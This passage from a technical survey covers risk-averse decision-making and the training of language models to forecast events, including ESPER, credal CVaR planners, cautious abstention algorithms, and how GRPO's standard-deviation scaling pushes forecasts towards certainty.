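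They proved that this kind of agent can consistently achieve a target only if knowing the target doesn't change the odds of what happens after each action. In the earlier example, the gamble wins 30% of the time, but among episodes with a return of 10 it wins every time. A target of 10 therefore doesn't meet the condition, but a target of 5 does, because the safe action has only one possible result.

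Their method, ESPER, replaces each episode's actual return with a label that excludes luck. It has three stages:

1. One network sorts the episodes into groups. Its training rewards groups that help predict the agent's actions but penalises groups that help another network predict the environment's next state. If the groups separated winning gambles from losing ones, they would reveal the next state, so training discourages that split.
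2. ESPER calculates the average return in each group.
3. A Decision Transformer trains on the same episodes with these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the example with 1,000 episodes, all the gambles ideally form one group labeled −4, and the safe episodes form another labeled 5. No episode is labeled 10, and the highest request the agent has learned to meet is 5.

The researchers compared ESPER with the ordinary Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions that are rare in the data. The table gives each method's best average return over three runs, out of a possible 1.

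| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. An agent can win by playing well or by stacking pieces on the right and hoping the opponent doesn't block them, and the recorded wins include both. The Decision Transformer's result is uncertain, because the paper's text says it never averaged more than 0.2. A simpler return-conditioned network averaged 0.24. In 2048, a sliding puzzle where new tiles appear at random, the Decision Transformer did no better with five million recorded frames than with 5% of them. ESPER's results came closer to the requested return as the data grew.

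ESPER is also better calibrated, meaning that it usually achieves an average return close to the one requested. An operator can therefore choose a target without first trying many in the real environment. The labels are unreliable when a group has too few episodes to include the rare disasters, but more data fixes this error.

ESPER also needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings and the groups it finds. An early version of the proof contained an error. Yang and colleagues, who proposed a later method called Dichotomy of Control, found a counterexample. The corrected guarantee applies only to agents that remember the whole episode, though in practice ESPER worked well without that memory.

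### Recent arguments and tests

*Success conditioning* means copying only the actions that led to success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes the failures involving luck to a mismatch between what counts as success and what the designer wants to maximise. When the two agree, according to the paper, copying successes improves a policy cautiously, and the danger is that the policy changes too little.

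A simplified version of Connect Four shows the difference. Suppose half of the recorded games use a strategy that always wins and half use a trick that wins 20% of the time, for an overall win rate of 60%. The trick accounts for only a sixth of the wins, so an agent that copies the winning games wins about 87% of the time. It still sometimes relies on luck, but copying the winners among its own new games would reduce the trick's share of its play to about 4%. If two strategies instead win 51% and 49% of the time, one round of copying moves an even split only to 51–49.

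In the gamble that pays 10 or −10, by contrast, treating only a return of 10 as success makes the agent do worse, because it ignores both the size of the losses and the value of a certain 5. If success meant a return of at least 5, the agent would copy the safe action 77% of the time, and its average return would rise from 0.5 to about 2.9. The success criterion therefore explains the harmful gambling, but the designer still has to choose one that favours the action with the better average.

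The same choice arises with language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* interprets common methods of training them on human preferences as large-scale conditioning on preferred outcomes. For example, a trading agent trained only on its most profitable runs could learn to copy the luckiest bets.

Rawat (2026) tested return-conditioned agents on a pricing problem with random demand. A shop has 20 periods to sell 30 perishable units. It chooses a price from 1 to 10 each period and pays 2 for each unit left at the end. The agents learned from 500 recorded selling seasons, in which prices usually suited the level of demand but some were chosen at random. The table shows each method's average return as a percentage of the optimum.

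| Method | 15% random prices | 90% random prices |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation, no requested return | 96.8% | 95–97% |
| Small return-conditioned network | 97.0% | 86% |
| Decision Transformer | 96.3% | 86% |
| CQL | 92.6% | about 92% |
| Value learning without pessimism | 24.7% | 17–27% |

With good records, asking for a return added almost nothing. The small network's lead over plain imitation is within the margin of error, and the Decision Transformer scored slightly lower than plain imitation, although the survey's text ranks it higher. This was also a mild test of the luck problem. The requested return was about 184 and the optimal policy averages 192, so the agents didn't need exceptional demand to meet the request. An analysis by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, cited by Rawat, found that requesting very high returns favours actions with a good best case over those with a good average.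 The method recovers the optimal policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic or the request matches what that policy would earn.

When 90% of the recorded prices were random, both return-conditioned methods fell well behind plain imitation, which could still pick out the most common price for each level of demand. Rawat attributes the drop to a lack of examples near the requested return. Luck may also have contributed, because a shop that sets most of its prices at random probably needs unusually strong demand to earn 184, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

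## Caution about hazards the agent has not yet met

Suppose the drone has flown the ridge twenty times without a crash, so its best estimate of the crash rate is zero. It then expects 14 even in its worst outcomes and prefers the ridge to the valley, however risk-averse its designer has made it. CVaR multiplies the estimated probability of bad outcomes by up to 1/α. At α = 0.1 it can raise a 1% crash risk to 10%, but it leaves an estimated risk of zero unchanged.

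The drone can protect itself by judging the ridge by the least favourable of several candidate crash rates, as an ambiguity-averse agent does. Statisticians call such a set of plausible probability distributions a *credal set*. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, combine credal sets with CVaR. They compare the probability of the record under a candidate rate p with its probability under the best-fitting rate, and in their driving tests they keep p if the ratio is at least 0.15. After k passes without a crash, this condition is (1 − p)ᵏ ≥ 0.15, so the highest plausible rate is

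$$\bar p = 1 - 0.15^{1/k}$$

This crash rate is 85% after one pass, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. At α = 0.2, a 9% crash rate gives the ridge a CVaR of about 3, compared with 10 for the valley, so the drone takes the valley even though it has never seen a crash.

### A driving test with barely explored cells

Löhr and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where a car has to reach a goal. The direct road takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash. A detour takes 26 steps and is safe. Each step subtracts 1 from the return, reaching the goal adds 40, and a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive. The direct road ends in a crash on about 27% of drives, but its average return is 20.4, compared with 14 for the detour.

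The car plans its route from a fixed record and learns nothing while driving. The record contains 1,000 crash-free passes over each ordinary cell but only k passes over each hazard cell, with k between 1 and 50. Löhr and colleagues compared three agents:

- **The average-reward agent** uses the best-fitting crash rates and ignores risk. It almost always drove through the hazard.
- **The best-estimate CVaR agent** uses the same rates but maximises the average of its worst tenth of drives. If the record shows no crashes on the direct road, the agent expects a return of 32 every time and takes it. Once its estimates approach the true 10% per cell, crashes fill the whole worst tenth and it switches to the detour.
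- **The credal agent** maximises the same CVaR under the least favourable plausible rates. It took the detour at every k and never crashed. With few passes it avoids the hazard cells because they might be dangerous, and with many passes because it knows that they are.

On a larger map, the direct route crosses a belt of 329 hazard cells, twelve cells deep. Each cell has a crash risk of 1.2%, so crossing twelve of them carries a 13.5% risk of crashing.

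| Passes over each hazard cell | Average-reward agent | Best-estimate CVaR agent | Credal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 67 | Shortcut | Shortcut | Detour |
| 90 | Shortcut | Shortcut in 73% of runs | Detour |
| 167 to 400 | Shortcut | Detour | Detour |

The best-estimate CVaR agent probably switches so late because it can often find a path through the belt that uses only cells with clean records. As with the drone's ten mountain routes, it selects the options with the luckiest records. After 67 passes over each cell, about 45% of the cells still have clean records, but after 167 passes only 13% do.

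The credal agent's perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because every barely explored cell on these maps is dangerous. An agent that always took the detour would have done equally well. If the three cells on the smaller map's direct road were harmless, the credal agent would still avoid them after crossing each one 50 times without a crash. The highest plausible crash rate would still be 3.7% per cell, or nearly 11% for the road, which is high enough for the worst tenth of drives to consist entirely of crashes. Taking the detour would lose the agent 18 points per drive.

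The method also needs a safe option that the agent already knows well. After a thousand passes over each cell of the detour, the plausible crash risk for the whole route is 4.6%. With a hundred passes per cell, the same formula gives about 38%. The worst tenth of drives on both routes would then all be crashes, and the agent would choose the direct road because an early crash wastes fewer steps.

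A simulated hospital test by Löhr and colleagues penalizes blanket caution. The penalty is 20 for sending a patient with sepsis home and 8 for admitting a healthy patient to intensive care. The training data contains only about six sepsis patients with unusual symptoms. The credal method looks for training patients who resemble the new one and widens its credal set when it finds few. It reduced the CVaR of the penalty from 10.2, for an ordinary classifier, to 6.7, compared with 8 for admitting everyone. The mean penalty rose from 1.63 to 1.97.

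The researchers then removed all the unusual sepsis cases from training. A network trained to minimise CVaR had avoided catastrophic decisions when it was trained on even a few of these cases, but without them it failed in the same way as the ordinary classifier. The credal method's CVaR was 6.9 without these cases and 6.4 with all 120 of them.

### Planning against the worst of many sampled reward functions

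A designer can also represent what an agent doesn't know by training many networks on the same data and comparing their predictions in new situations. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, used this approach for rewards, and their paper reached journal publication in 2025. They trained 2,000 networks to predict rewards, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples. The planner then repeats three steps:

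1. It draws N networks at random.
2. It scores its current policy under the rewards each network predicts.
3. It adjusts the policy to do better under the k networks that gave the lowest scores.

With k = N, the planner maximises the average prediction. With k = 1 and N = 20, it maximises the worst of twenty predictions. If one network in ten predicts that an untried action is harmful, a draw of twenty contains at least one such network 88% of the time, so the prediction of harm affects most updates.

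In the paper's simplest test, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct, and the eleventh asks for help and always earns 0.25. After training, the researchers showed the agent pictures of clothing. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help with less than 2% of them, while the 1-of-20 planner asked for help with 89%. The planner also asked for help with 68% of images of letters, and the letters it didn't ask about usually looked like digits, such as *o* or *s*. It asked for help with only 2% of new digits, so its caution lost it little reward in familiar situations.

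The planner was not programmed to treat asking for help as safe. The networks all predicted a reward of 0.25 for it, but their predictions for the other actions differed. Ordinary CVaR training would have made no difference, because each action has a fixed reward for a given image, so there is no randomness to guard against.

When the planner had to choose one policy for a whole set of images, it was much less cautious and asked for help on 29% of clothing images and 6% of letters. A network can be pessimistic about one image and optimistic about another, so the most pessimistic network for the whole set is often not the most pessimistic for a particular image.

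The planner also needs enough experience to recognise a safe option. With only 1% of the digit images and some noise in the rewards, planning against worse cases no longer made it ask for help, because the networks hadn't yet learned that asking gave a steady reward. With 10% of the images, planning against worse cases again made it ask for help, and the effect was stronger than with the full set. In another test, asking for help was the worst action unless a signal showed that help was available. The planner learned to ask only when it saw the signal, and otherwise chose digits with small penalties for a wrong answer.

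The last test was a small driving game. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road. When the researchers moved obstacles onto the road, the more cautious planners drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while the average-reward planner almost always drove at full speed. The cautious planners had reason to slow down only because some of the networks had extended the penalty for hitting obstacles in the ditches to obstacles on the road.

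Mohammedalamen and colleagues assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world and is uncertain only about rewards. The drone has nearly the opposite problem, since it knows that a crash is bad but not how likely one is. Their planner must also list every state and evaluate its policy exactly in each round, which limits it to small problems.

### Learning from practice how to respond to disagreement

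The methods described so far always treat disagreement as a reason for caution. Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an agent could instead learn the right response to disagreement from experience. They train several agents on familiar tasks and then freeze them. A top-level agent receives only the frozen agents' value estimates, and it trains on the familiar tasks and on some tasks that the frozen agents haven't seen.

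If the frozen agents value the ridge at 13, 14 and 14, the top-level agent learns that it can rely on estimates that agree so closely. If they value it at 14, 6 and −9, it learns from the results what tends to happen after such a spread. Grau-Moya and colleagues report that agents trained this way became sensitive to ambiguity in basic decision experiments.

The top-level agent becomes cautious or bold depending on whether disagreement led to losses or gains in practice, so it doesn't have to avoid everything unfamiliar. The designer doesn't need to specify a safe action, provided that some available action did well in the unfamiliar practice tasks. But if those tasks contained only pleasant surprises, the agent may be reckless when it meets a real hazard.

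If the top-level agent could also observe the situation itself, it could learn different default actions for different situations. Grau-Moya and colleagues warn that it might then learn to ignore the frozen agents, so their disagreement would no longer help it in a new situation.

### When an error cannot be undone

A learning agent can correct the hot stove effect by being optimistic about options it has rarely tried. Liaw and Plaut (2026) argue in *Learning When Not to Learn* that this optimism is reasonable only if later gains can make up for early mistakes.

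In the model, the agent observes a situation x in each of T rounds and either commits to an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and doesn't reveal what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The norm ‖x‖ is the situation's distance from the familiar ones, and the average reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance.

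Suppose committing earns 1 − L‖x‖, and extreme situations are common enough that the average distance ‖x‖ is infinite. An algorithm that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected *regret* (the reward it loses compared with the best choice in each round). Many standard algorithms start by trying every action once, so they would fail here.

Caution can't always solve the problem either. Suppose every situation is at distance T. In one possible world committing always earns 1, and in another it always earns 1 − LT. The agent can find out which world it is in only by committing. If it commits even once, it loses about LT in the bad world, and if it never commits, it misses out on T in the good one. If the two worlds are equally likely, the expected regret grows in proportion to T whatever the agent does.

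Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only when the input x is within about ln T of zero, where T is the number of time steps. It divides this range into small boxes, keeps an average reward for each, and abstains in a box once its average is below zero by more than the possible error. Suppose x is how far the wind differs from its usual strength, the drone plans for 1,000 days, and L is 1. The drone then flies only when the difference is below about 6.9, and otherwise stays at the depot. One flight in that range can lose at most about 7, apart from noise.

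Within the trusted region the algorithm is fairly bold, because it keeps committing in each box until the results show that this is harmful. With n features describing each situation and σ measuring the noise in rewards, its expected regret is at most a constant times

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} \;+\; T\cdot P(\|x\|\ge \ln T)$$

The first part covers mistakes within the trusted region. The second covers rewards the agent may give up out of caution when a situation is too unusual. For any fixed distribution of situations, the average regret per round eventually falls to zero, but it may fall very slowly. With ten features the exponent is 11/12, so even without the logarithms, a million rounds reduce the bound on average regret only to about a third.

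The agent also has to know L and the noise level in advance, and situations must be independent draws from one distribution. The limit on how fast rewards change excludes hazards like a cliff edge, where one more step leads from safety to a fall. Abstaining must be safe everywhere, so the assumption fails for a drone that can abstain safely at the depot but not halfway along the ridge.

The agent survives every loss in this model, so the guarantee doesn't cover a crash that destroys the drone. Liaw and Plaut suggest studying a stricter model of catastrophe, in which the agent can enter situations it can't escape. Their algorithm also never expands its trusted region during a run, so it learns nothing about situations outside that region. They suggest expanding the region around boxes where committing has proved beneficial.

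### A margin of caution that shrinks as beliefs sharpen

Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, link the amount of caution directly to the agent's beliefs. Their framework, RATTL, starts with a list of possible types of environment. The agent gives each type z a probability b(z) and updates it after each observation. It then plans for the worst outcome probabilities within a distance ε of its average prediction, where

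$$\varepsilon = \beta H(b), \qquad H(b) = -\sum_z b(z)\ln b(z)$$

H is the *entropy* of the beliefs, which is highest when all types seem equally likely and zero when the agent is certain. The designer chooses β to set the overall strength of the caution.

How an agent measures the distance between its model and an alternative affects whether it can guard against unseen hazards. A common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes infinite if the alternative gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability in the agent's model. A planner that uses this measure, like one that uses CVaR, can't guard against such a catastrophe. RATTL instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. In one example, the agent's model predicts a value of 57.5 and gives a catastrophe zero probability. At ε = 0.25, the worst case is −3.4 with the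 Kullback–Leibler divergence and −345 with the Wasserstein distance.

Ganguly and Křetínský prove that the value of RATTL's plan is at least that of a similar planner whose margin stays at its maximum, and at most the average value the agent could achieve if it knew the type from the start. These limits apply to the calculated value and don't guarantee safe behaviour in any particular run. The entropy measures uncertainty only among the types on the list. If the real hazard isn't one of them, the agent can become certain of a wrong type and reduce its margin to zero.

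In the paper's worked example, an agent can cross a bridge by sprinting, which carries a penalty of 1, or by crawling, which carries a penalty of 20. Reaching the other side earns a reward of 100, and falling carries a penalty of 1,000. Crawling always succeeds, but sprinting succeeds only if the bridge is benign. RATTL crawls until it is 98.3% sure that the bridge is benign, then sprints.

An agent that maximised expected reward would switch at the same point as one using RATTL. RATTL's worst case includes a fall while crawling as well as while sprinting, so near the switch the margin lowers the value of both actions equally. If the agent treated crawling as known to be safe and applied the margin only to sprinting, it would wait until it was about 99.8% sure before switching. The extra caution affects the choice only if the agent is more certain about its default action than about the alternative.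 Ganguly and Křetínský calculated these values directly and haven't yet tested RATTL on an agent that learns.

Crawling also gives the agent no information about the bridge, because crawling succeeds on both types. An agent that starts 50% sure would crawl across the same bridge every day and remain 50% sure. The proof that RATTL eventually behaves like a fully informed agent assumes that RATTL keeps taking actions that distinguish the types. A cautious agent may avoid those actions, so it needs a safer source of evidence, such as an inspection of the bridge or a record of other agents' crossings.

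## Training language models to forecast from resolved events

Elections, court rulings and price movements do not depend on a forecaster's predictions, so learning from them avoids the hot stove effect. Developers have begun to train language models on such events. Whether this training produces calibrated probabilities depends on the reward and, less obviously, on how the learning algorithm scales it.

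### The training loop

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, divide the work between two models. The *predictor* is the language model in training. It receives a question, such as whether a court will rule by a certain date, along with news published before a cutoff date. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability p. The *resolver*, a separate model with frozen weights, reads later sources and decides whether the event happened. The predictor then receives the logarithmic score as its reward:

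$$R = y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

Here y is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not.

The predictor answers each question several times. Training makes the better-scoring answers and the reasoning that led to them more likely, although only the answers are graded. Developers can train on events that have already resolved, instead of waiting for new outcomes, by hiding everything published after the cutoff.

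It is hard to hide outcomes from a model that is trained to forecast events that have already resolved. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leaks through the material the model is given to make a forecast from leaks through its original training text, which may already contain the outcome. The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If a researcher in 2026 keeps only resolved questions, "Will this happen before 2030?" is included only if the event has already happened.

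Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, took precautions against several such leaks. They tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, and placed every test forecast after the last training question had resolved. They used another language model to flag news articles that revealed too much. During training, the model saw each question only once, because on a second pass it could remember the outcome.

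### Rewards for honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.6 on average, whether its stated confidence is 60% or 100%. A wrong guess also earns the same reward as "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term to this reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

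$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the model does best by stating q = p. Its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

The logarithmic score would not work in place of the Brier term here. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. The wrong answer would score higher on average whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct. A forecaster of public events can't choose the outcome this way, so the logarithmic score is safe for forecasting them.

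Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often had good reason to be unsure.

| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
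| Correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness scored almost exactly what it would have scored by giving 100% confidence every time. It was wrong on 37% of questions, its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.37, and its confidence did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at all. Adding the Brier term removed most of this error and lowered accuracy by about one point, but calibration error on unfamiliar datasets was still 0.21. Training a second model to judge the first one's answers worked nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 on familiar datasets and 0.24 on unfamiliar ones, but it requires running two large models.

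*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward for models that choose from a fixed list of options. The model samples an option from its own probabilities, then earns 1 minus that option's probability if the option is right and loses that probability if it is wrong. An option with a probability of 70% therefore earns 0.3 or loses 0.7, which averages zero if the option is right 70% of the time. On average, training on this reward moves the model in the direction that lowers its Brier score. The reward depends only on the result of the chosen option, so it suits agents that never learn how the alternatives would have turned out.

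### How GRPO pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1

Many developers train reasoning models with *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which needs no critic. For each question, the model produces a group of answers with rewards r₁ to r_G. GRPO gives answer i the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If the correct answer is fixed, as in arithmetic, dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the update for a question but not which answers it favours. If the outcome is random, the standard deviation depends on what happens, and the division can make a wrong forecast look better than the right one.

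Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model's four forecasts are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The reward is minus the Brier score.

| Forecast | Reward minus mean, event happens | Reward minus mean, event doesn't happen | Average without division | Average with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | **+0.015** | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
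| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | **+0.38** |

Without dividing by the standard deviation, the correct forecast of 70% has the highest average advantage. But the standard deviation of the four rewards is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't, so dividing by it shrinks the penalty for a confident miss by a factor of about three relative to the gain from a confident hit. The forecast of 90% then has the highest average advantage, and GRPO makes it more likely.

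Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derived a formula for the distorted target, which extends an earlier analysis of yes-or-no events. If outcome k has a true probability q_k given the available evidence, and the rewards have a standard deviation σ_k when k happens, training with large groups pulls the forecast towards

$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j q_j/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)}$$

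where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, 0.7/0.057 is about 12.3 and 0.3/0.168 is about 1.8, so the target is 87% instead of 70%.

The target also moves as the model changes. When all the forecasts are close to some value f, the ratio of the two standard deviations is about (1 − f)/f under both the Brier and the logarithmic score. The odds of the new target are then the event's true odds multiplied by the odds of f. If the true probability is 70% and the model starts there, training moves its forecasts towards 84%, then towards 93%, and eventually towards certainty.

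Ye and colleagues point out that with more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. Subtracting the mean is harmless by comparison because it leaves the average direction of the update unchanged.

### Tests of the distortion

The earlier analysis, *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), compared GRPO with PPO and RLOO. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward, while PPO subtracts a critic's prediction. Unlike GRPO, neither method divides by the group's standard deviation. One test used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of a "yes". In the other, a language model with 4 billion parameters predicted whether suppressing a gene in real laboratory experiments would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. The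 reward was the logarithmic score.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial questions | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial questions, GRPO ended up forecasting 1%, the lowest available value, for every category with a true probability below one half, and 99% for every category above it. Accuracy barely differed between the methods, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem. The gene results may overstate how much harm GRPO does in practice. The GRPO model's validation score began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec kept a late version to see where the forecasts would settle. A developer who stopped at the best validation score would probably have found a milder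 bias.

Ye and colleagues found the same effect in a much larger model that forecasts news events. They trained it on the logarithmic score with and without the division, then measured its Brier score, summing the squared errors over all possible outcomes. The model scored 0.731 before training, 0.779 after training with the division, and 0.687 after training without it. Training with the division therefore made its forecasts worse, although its accuracy in picking the most likely outcome was not significantly different.

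In the 2025 test by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of forecasts from ordinary GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Extreme forecasts can be right, so this share doesn't prove overconfidence, but a forecast of exactly 0 for an event that is merely unlikely is wrong. Removing the division also made some answers contain gibberish or switch to Chinese mid-sentence, and the researchers had to add penalties for this.

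### Learning from one outcome per question

Each event happens only once, so a good forecast can receive a lower reward than a bad one. If a fair die lands on six, a forecast of 100% for six scores better than the correct forecast of 1/6. Under a proper scoring rule, the correct forecast scores best only on average, and its advantage can take many events to show. With the Brier score, if each event has a 70% chance, it takes about 84 events for a forecast of 70% to beat a forecast of 90% by twice the standard error. If each has a 1% chance, it takes about 1,600 events for a forecast of 1% to beat a forecast of zero by the same margin.

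Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this noise matters. He took arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage, and randomly set the label to 100 with that probability and to 0 otherwise. A small model trained on one set of these random labels did almost as well as one trained on the true answers, but with another set it did little better than a model rewarded only for the format of its answers.

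Levy concluded that training on prediction-market prices, which stand in for the unknown probabilities, is better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way came closer to the market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, did. But this measures agreement with the market, not accuracy about events, and training a model only to match prices does not reward it for improving on them. The GRPO formula in his thesis also divides by the standard deviation, which may explain part of the trouble with random labels but would not cause that trouble when the label is a fixed price.

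Another way to get more from each outcome is to ask for forecasts on several dates. Ye and colleagues used 1,028 events with a total of 3,965 forecast dates. Training on several dates per event instead of one lowered the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626. The improvement was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead but only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The extra dates train the model on different evidence but add no independent outcomes, since all forecasts of an event share the same one.

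Noise affects the reasoning as well as the final number. The model writes its argument before it receives a reward, so the argument can't cite the outcome. But training reinforces whichever argument led to a forecast closer to the outcome, even if the argument was bad. Over many different questions, these lucky gains should cancel out, because a proper score penalises the same overconfidence when events turn out the other way. They don't cancel if the model copies its best-scoring argument for each question, which is the same mistake as copying gambles that happened to win. In the example with four forecasts, the best score goes to 90% or 60%, depending on the outcome, and never to the correct 70%.

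A model's written reasoning may not explain its forecasts, even when they are calibrated. Bereket and Leskovec caution that their models' accurate probabilities don't necessarily reflect careful reasoning about uncertainty in the preceding text.

### Results on real events

For the 2025 test, Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet money on events. They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model received news headlines, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions. ReMax is another algorithm that subtracts a baseline without dividing, and its result in the table combines seven forecasts per question.

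| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training clearly improved the original model. The combined forecast also beat o1, then a leading reasoning model, by a statistically significant margin. The model trained with GRPO had a similar lead over o1, but it was not statistically significant. Both trained models remained well behind the market.

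*Future-as-Label* tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5,120 generated questions with GRPO without the division. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, training lowered the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and the calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. On 500 generated questions, the Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198 and the calibration error from 0.173 to 0.060. On both sets, the trained model also beat a model about seven times its size that had not received this training.

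The starting point was weak, since a forecaster that always predicts 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. The paper also compares the trained model only with untrained models from the same family, not with people or a market. However, the calibration error of 0.060 is better than it looks, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of about 0.04 by chance with 500 questions spread evenly over ten bins.

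Lightning Rod Labs has a commercial interest in both papers. Three of the 2025 paper's five authors work there, and the company's proprietary software generated the additional questions. All four of the 2026 paper's authors work there, and the paper directs readers to the company's data-generation platform. They have released the 2026 model and its training data, so outsiders can check those results.

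Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, also learns to gather its own evidence. It searches a dated archive of news articles, reads the ones it selects, and can run short programs before forecasting. The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Amazon, started with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it on Polymarket events up to February 2026. They tested it on events from March to May 2026 in two collections: Forecast-Dojo, which some of the researchers created, and FutureX.

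| Forecaster | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, FutureX | Log-score gap to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.680 | 0.727 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 | 0.726 |
| AlphaBet | 0.626 | 0.528 | 0.399 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.663 | 0.514 | 0.530 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.364 |

These scores can't be compared with those from the yes-or-no tests, because giving K outcomes equal probabilities scores 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two outcomes and 0.875 for eight (*Forecast-Dojo*, 2026). The last column shows how much better the market's logarithmic score was on the Forecast-Dojo events. By this measure, the untrained model did no better than giving every outcome the same probability.

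Ye and colleagues tested where AlphaBet's gains came from by giving different models the same sets of articles. Using the articles AlphaBet had found instead of those the untrained model had found lowered the Brier score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Using AlphaBet instead of the untrained model to forecast from the articles lowered it by about 0.06. So most of the improvement came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

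### Standing against frontier models and people

AlphaBet matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Forecast-Dojo, though Sonnet did somewhat better on FutureX. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, and it had no comparable forecasting training. In the test with fixed articles, a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 0.612 using AlphaBet's articles, compared with 0.628 for AlphaBet and 0.686 for the untrained GLM-4.5-Air. Training on outcomes can thus bring a mid-sized model close to stronger general models, but these tests don't show that it makes the model better than them.

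The human benchmark in these tests is the market price, which combines the judgements of many bettors. In the 2025 test, training closed about two fifths of the original model's gap to the market. AlphaBet closed a little under half of its gap in the logarithmic score. The market's probability for the actual outcome was still about 1.5 times AlphaBet's, on a geometric average. None of the three tests compared a trained model with individual expert forecasters.

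A ranking across papers would mean little because the questions, dates and available evidence all differ. Xu and colleagues decline to make one in their survey, citing an audit that found 12 benchmark papers often omitted important details of how the systems ran.

A model whose forecasts score worse than the market's may still provide information that the market's forecasts lack. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) distinguishes whether a model should replace an existing forecast from whether it can improve one. Suppose the market gives every event in a set a 50% chance. A model gives 90% to half of them, of which 60% happen, and 10% to the rest, of which 40% happen. The model's Brier score is 0.33, worse than the market's 0.25. But an operator who learns to treat the model's 90% as 60% and its 10% as 40% scores 0.24, better than both.

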